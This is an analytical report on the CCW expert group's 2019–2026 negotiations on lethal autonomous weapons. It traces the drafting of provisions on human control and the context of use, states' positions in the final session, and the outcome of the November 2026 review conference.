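The GGE adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Ten came from its work the year before, and the new one concerned human–machine interaction, a broad term for the part people play in operating a weapon. Under this principle, the interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use complies with international law. States deciding how much interaction a weapon needs should consider the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole, among other factors.

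The principle made context relevant but did not specify how it should affect human control. A navy could cite it to justify looser control of weapons in empty waters, or a critic to demand stricter control near a port. Another principle asks states that develop or acquire new weapons to consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them, but does not require states to give up a weapon because of either risk. According to SIPRI, there was a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but states still disagreed about whether more regulation was needed.

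The group's next major report, in 2023, was more practical. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life. Under the 2023 report, states should also limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation.

### The rolling text of December 2025

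In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The chair's rolling text became the working draft. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to keep both the use and the effects of these weapons within the law. States "should" ensure this through measures that include the following:

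- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
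- Limit its operation to "a defined perimeter" and its use to military objects.

The draft set no maximum size for the perimeter and no condition on what could be inside it. A perimeter around a quiet patch of ocean would qualify, and so would one around the approaches to a busy port. The measure limited how far a weapon could travel, but it did not restrict autonomous weapons to any particular setting.

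Two other provisions came closer to what critics of context-based limits wanted. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". This resembles the judgement-first view, because it rules out settings where people cannot foresee what the weapon will do. Under the other, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This would have only partly answered the proliferation objection, since it did not cover sales of weapons that were lawful in some settings.

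### The ICRC's two additions

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 no longer restricted the weapons to military targets of a particular kind. In its August working paper, the ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two additions:

- A ban in all circumstances on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
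- A rule restricting the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

Both additions would leave commanders fewer decisions to make based on context. At present, an army might argue that an autonomous weapon that targets soldiers is acceptable in a desert without civilians, but the ban would apply there too.

The rule on military objectives would prevent a navy from using emptier water to justify attacking a riskier type of target. An autonomous weapon could not attack a freighter believed to be carrying troops, or a tanker carrying the enemy's oil, even in mid-ocean. It could still attack a destroyer, and the commander would still have to consider the context when deciding how long the weapon could search and whether somebody had to watch it. The rule would therefore do little to protect a ferry close to a destroyer outside a port.

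States do not appear to have adopted either addition. The chair did not mention them when listing the main changes to the draft on 3 September or when summarising the adopted report the following week. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from 3 December, urges states to revisit the ban on weapons that target people.

### "Control and human judgement"

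The group's final session opened on 31 August. Much of the argument concerned paragraphs 35 to 38 of the draft, which dealt in turn with the applicable law, the human role, the relevant context and the measures states could take. On 1 September the chair proposed new wording for all four. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records reactions from 29 speakers that afternoon.

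The chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Context-appropriate" had already been removed, and a separate paragraph now listed the factors that make up the context. These were the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole, in almost the same wording as the 2019 principle.

The word order mattered because "human" could describe both nouns in the old phrase but only "judgement" in the new one. Pakistan objected that referring to "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed the change because readers might take the old phrase to require people to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Britain thought human control was only part of a broader set of controls, which includes how armed forces govern their equipment.

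Greece accepted the new order because the next sentence stated that human beings exercise the control, which removed most of the ambiguity. Canada and Bulgaria accepted the new order only if that sentence stayed.

Delegations also disagreed about whether judgement comes before control. Pakistan and Japan said the African Group had told the meeting the previous day that it does. Pakistan concluded that the text should put "judgement" first. Japan agreed with the African Group but supported putting "control" first. China described judgement as embedded in control, yet preferred the original order. A state's preferred wording therefore did not reliably show how it thought the two were related.

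The African Group's principle is also weaker than the view Human Rights Watch put forward in 2025, that the required judgement comes first and determines whether a commander may use the weapon in a given context at all. A commander can exercise judgement first and still treat an empty sea as a reason to rely on limits set before launch. Britain, Canada and Japan described roughly that sequence, in which people consider the context, judge what the law requires and then choose the measures of control.

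### Whether a decision before launch is enough

Under the chair's wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's expected effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan warned that this determination could become a substitute for control. A government could decide in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully and claim to have met the requirement, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

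Israel objected to the same phrase for the opposite reason. It thought the phrase might require a person to make a determination for every use, and it wanted the paragraph to cover only whether the use was lawful. People could then exercise control through design, settings and planning.

Norway accepted that a determination before activation could be enough in some cases but not all. The duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, for example when a fishing fleet sails into the search area.

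Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. In May 2025 it had given the open sea as an example of a place where less direct control might be needed, so the new proposal shows that it did not think a sparse setting was enough by itself. Taken literally, the proposal would have ruled out using the frigate's anti-ship weapon without a data link, even where there was little other shipping.

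Singapore thought the proposal contradicted the idea of autonomy. When missiles will arrive within seconds, a person may have no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can stop the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to abort it.

Norway answered Singapore by reading the proposal more narrowly. On its reading, if the law requires a person to make a judgement at a particular time, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that time. This would not require constant control, and it handles Singapore's example reasonably well because there may be nothing new to judge in the last few seconds. Finland's point about weapons that nobody can recall is also strongest for short flights, because a missile may pass its point of no return seconds before impact, while an underwater vehicle without a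 communications link could pass it months before.

The United States acknowledged Ireland's concern about long delays between a person's judgement and a weapon's effects. It suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". That qualification matters most at sea, because a navy could say that intervention was not feasible wherever radio links are unavailable or risky. Navies most want autonomous weapons in those places, so the American proposal would have required least of them there, although the United States considered some assessment of the expected effects always necessary.

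### Duties, options and the number of engagements

Bangladesh complained that the chair's wording could turn the listed measures into options. Pakistan did not want states to choose from the list at their convenience, and Belgium wanted the list to be mandatory but not exhaustive. Israel, by contrast, proposed that the measures "can include, where appropriate" those listed. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support a text that required them in all circumstances.

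The chair's introduction to the list did not choose between these positions. Norway called it clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording helped secure agreement, but two governments could accept the same sentence and still disagree about whether a launch had violated it.

The ICRC thought every autonomous weapon needed all the measures, though the details would vary from case to case. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum search area or time. Even a mandatory version would therefore have left those limits to the commander, subject to the general rules of IHL. China thought the references to scale, duration and geographical scope were already too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target.

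Sri Lanka was most worried about the paragraph on context, fearing that armed forces would cite the operational context to lower the level of control. It wanted the main requirements to apply everywhere. It also called "indirect" control a loophole, though it accepted that the practical side of operations mattered and was willing to look for a compromise.

The chair had also deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway agreed that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the number, but wanted to restore it as concrete guidance. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked to restore it.

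Suppose an underwater vehicle carries six torpedoes and its software mistakes one class of ferry for a destroyer. Limits on time and area would not stop it from attacking six ferries. If it needed new permission after each attack, somebody might discover the mistake after the first. But without a communications link to receive that permission, the vehicle could attack only once. That would protect civilians but make the vehicle much less useful to the navy.

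Switzerland thought the group had already reduced the list of practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

### From the revised draft to the adopted report

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, which the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting describes. The chair kept the separate paragraph on context but adjusted it as a compromise. One measure now followed the 2023 report in essence, with some clarification. That report listed duration and geographical scope but not the number of engagements.

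The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture, acquisition and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of transferred weapons being diverted to other users. The deletion removed the provision that dealt most directly with the proliferation objection, although the chair said the matter could return in future negotiations.

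The text changed again on the last day. In the last recorded meeting before the adoption, Turkey referred to the rule on mission parameters as part of paragraph 36, but it had been in paragraph 37 the day before. An earlier paragraph had therefore been removed or merged with another. It may have been the separate paragraph on context, whose factors could have moved elsewhere.

The transcripts show how the main provisions developed, although delegates finished the text in a later meeting:

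| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Final week, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Context | Part of the main phrase | Separate paragraph in the revised draft; its final place is unclear |
| Area | Geographical scope and a defined perimeter | Geographical scope; no separate perimeter in the 1 September debate |
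| Number of engagements | Listed | Deleted by the chair; no recorded sign of its return |
| Transfers of unlawful weapons | States to refrain | Deleted on 3 September |

The adopted definition of an autonomous weapon also affects what the rules cover. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition a mixed success. The adopted definition keeps the core of the working definition, but the system must now be capable of engaging a target with loss of life as the result. Because the weapons and components only have to operate together, the combination that counts as a weapon may change from one attack to the next. For example, a network might take its target data from a satellite one day and a patrol aircraft another.

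The chair also clarified an exclusion for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript. The exclusion applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves. A weapon may therefore fall outside the definition if a frigate's crew identifies a particular squadron and sends the weapon after those ships. The definition does cover a weapon that the crew loads with the profile of a class of destroyer and that attacks whichever ship matches.

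### Which view the text favours

The agreed text is closer to Ireland's 2025 approach than to a strict judgement-first view. It calls for control and human judgement in general terms, and the drafts allowed people to exercise control indirectly. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A government that wants looser supervision at sea can accept the text without changing its policy.

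However, the text does not endorse the claim that fewer civilians always justify less control. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply everywhere. The draft also bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC considered this ban essential, and it gives the judgement-first view some support. A commander who knows nothing about the traffic in a search area would struggle to comply with it, even if the area turned out to be empty.

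Each state still has to decide how large an area its weapons may search, how long they may search it and whether anyone must be able to stop them. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference in September, Russia called human control important but wanted states to choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria worried that many national interpretations would undermine the law.

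Both countries were describing the same feature of the text, which lets armed forces adjust control to very different weapons but also set their own standards. If one navy allows a two-hour search without a link and another allows a three-month search, the text gives no figure for judging either.

### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

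States gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that whether it is legally binding will depend on the group's recommendation. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But any government that opposes a treaty can still block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.

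JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. In September, Russia had said that it considered existing international law fully applicable, saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages, including for compliance with IHL. It also wanted the talks to stay within the CCW, where its consent is necessary, unlike in the processes that banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

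The United States was less dismissive of new text in September. It called the draft a robust enough basis for further discussion, but wanted it to separate existing legal rules from measures that help states follow them. It noted that states belong to different treaties and interpret the law differently. A binding text could turn some of those measures into new duties, including some that the United States does not think IHL contains. This is likely one reason it opposes a treaty mandate, though its September statements were about the draft, not the mandate.

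Many more governments were ready to negotiate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 supported that position a year later. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the review conference. These figures measure slightly different things, since a state can want a treaty without supporting this draft. If all 98 states were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three-quarters of its membership.

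Austria argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the differences the GGE had failed to settle in its last week, and that only negotiations with a clear aim could. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations but says the report understates the group's progress.

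The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. It had warned in August that states needed to set limits before the weapons spread beyond control, and it repeated the call for action during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Its two additions and the deleted provision on transfers can still return in the new talks, but governments that want to keep control flexible will have the same power to block them as before.
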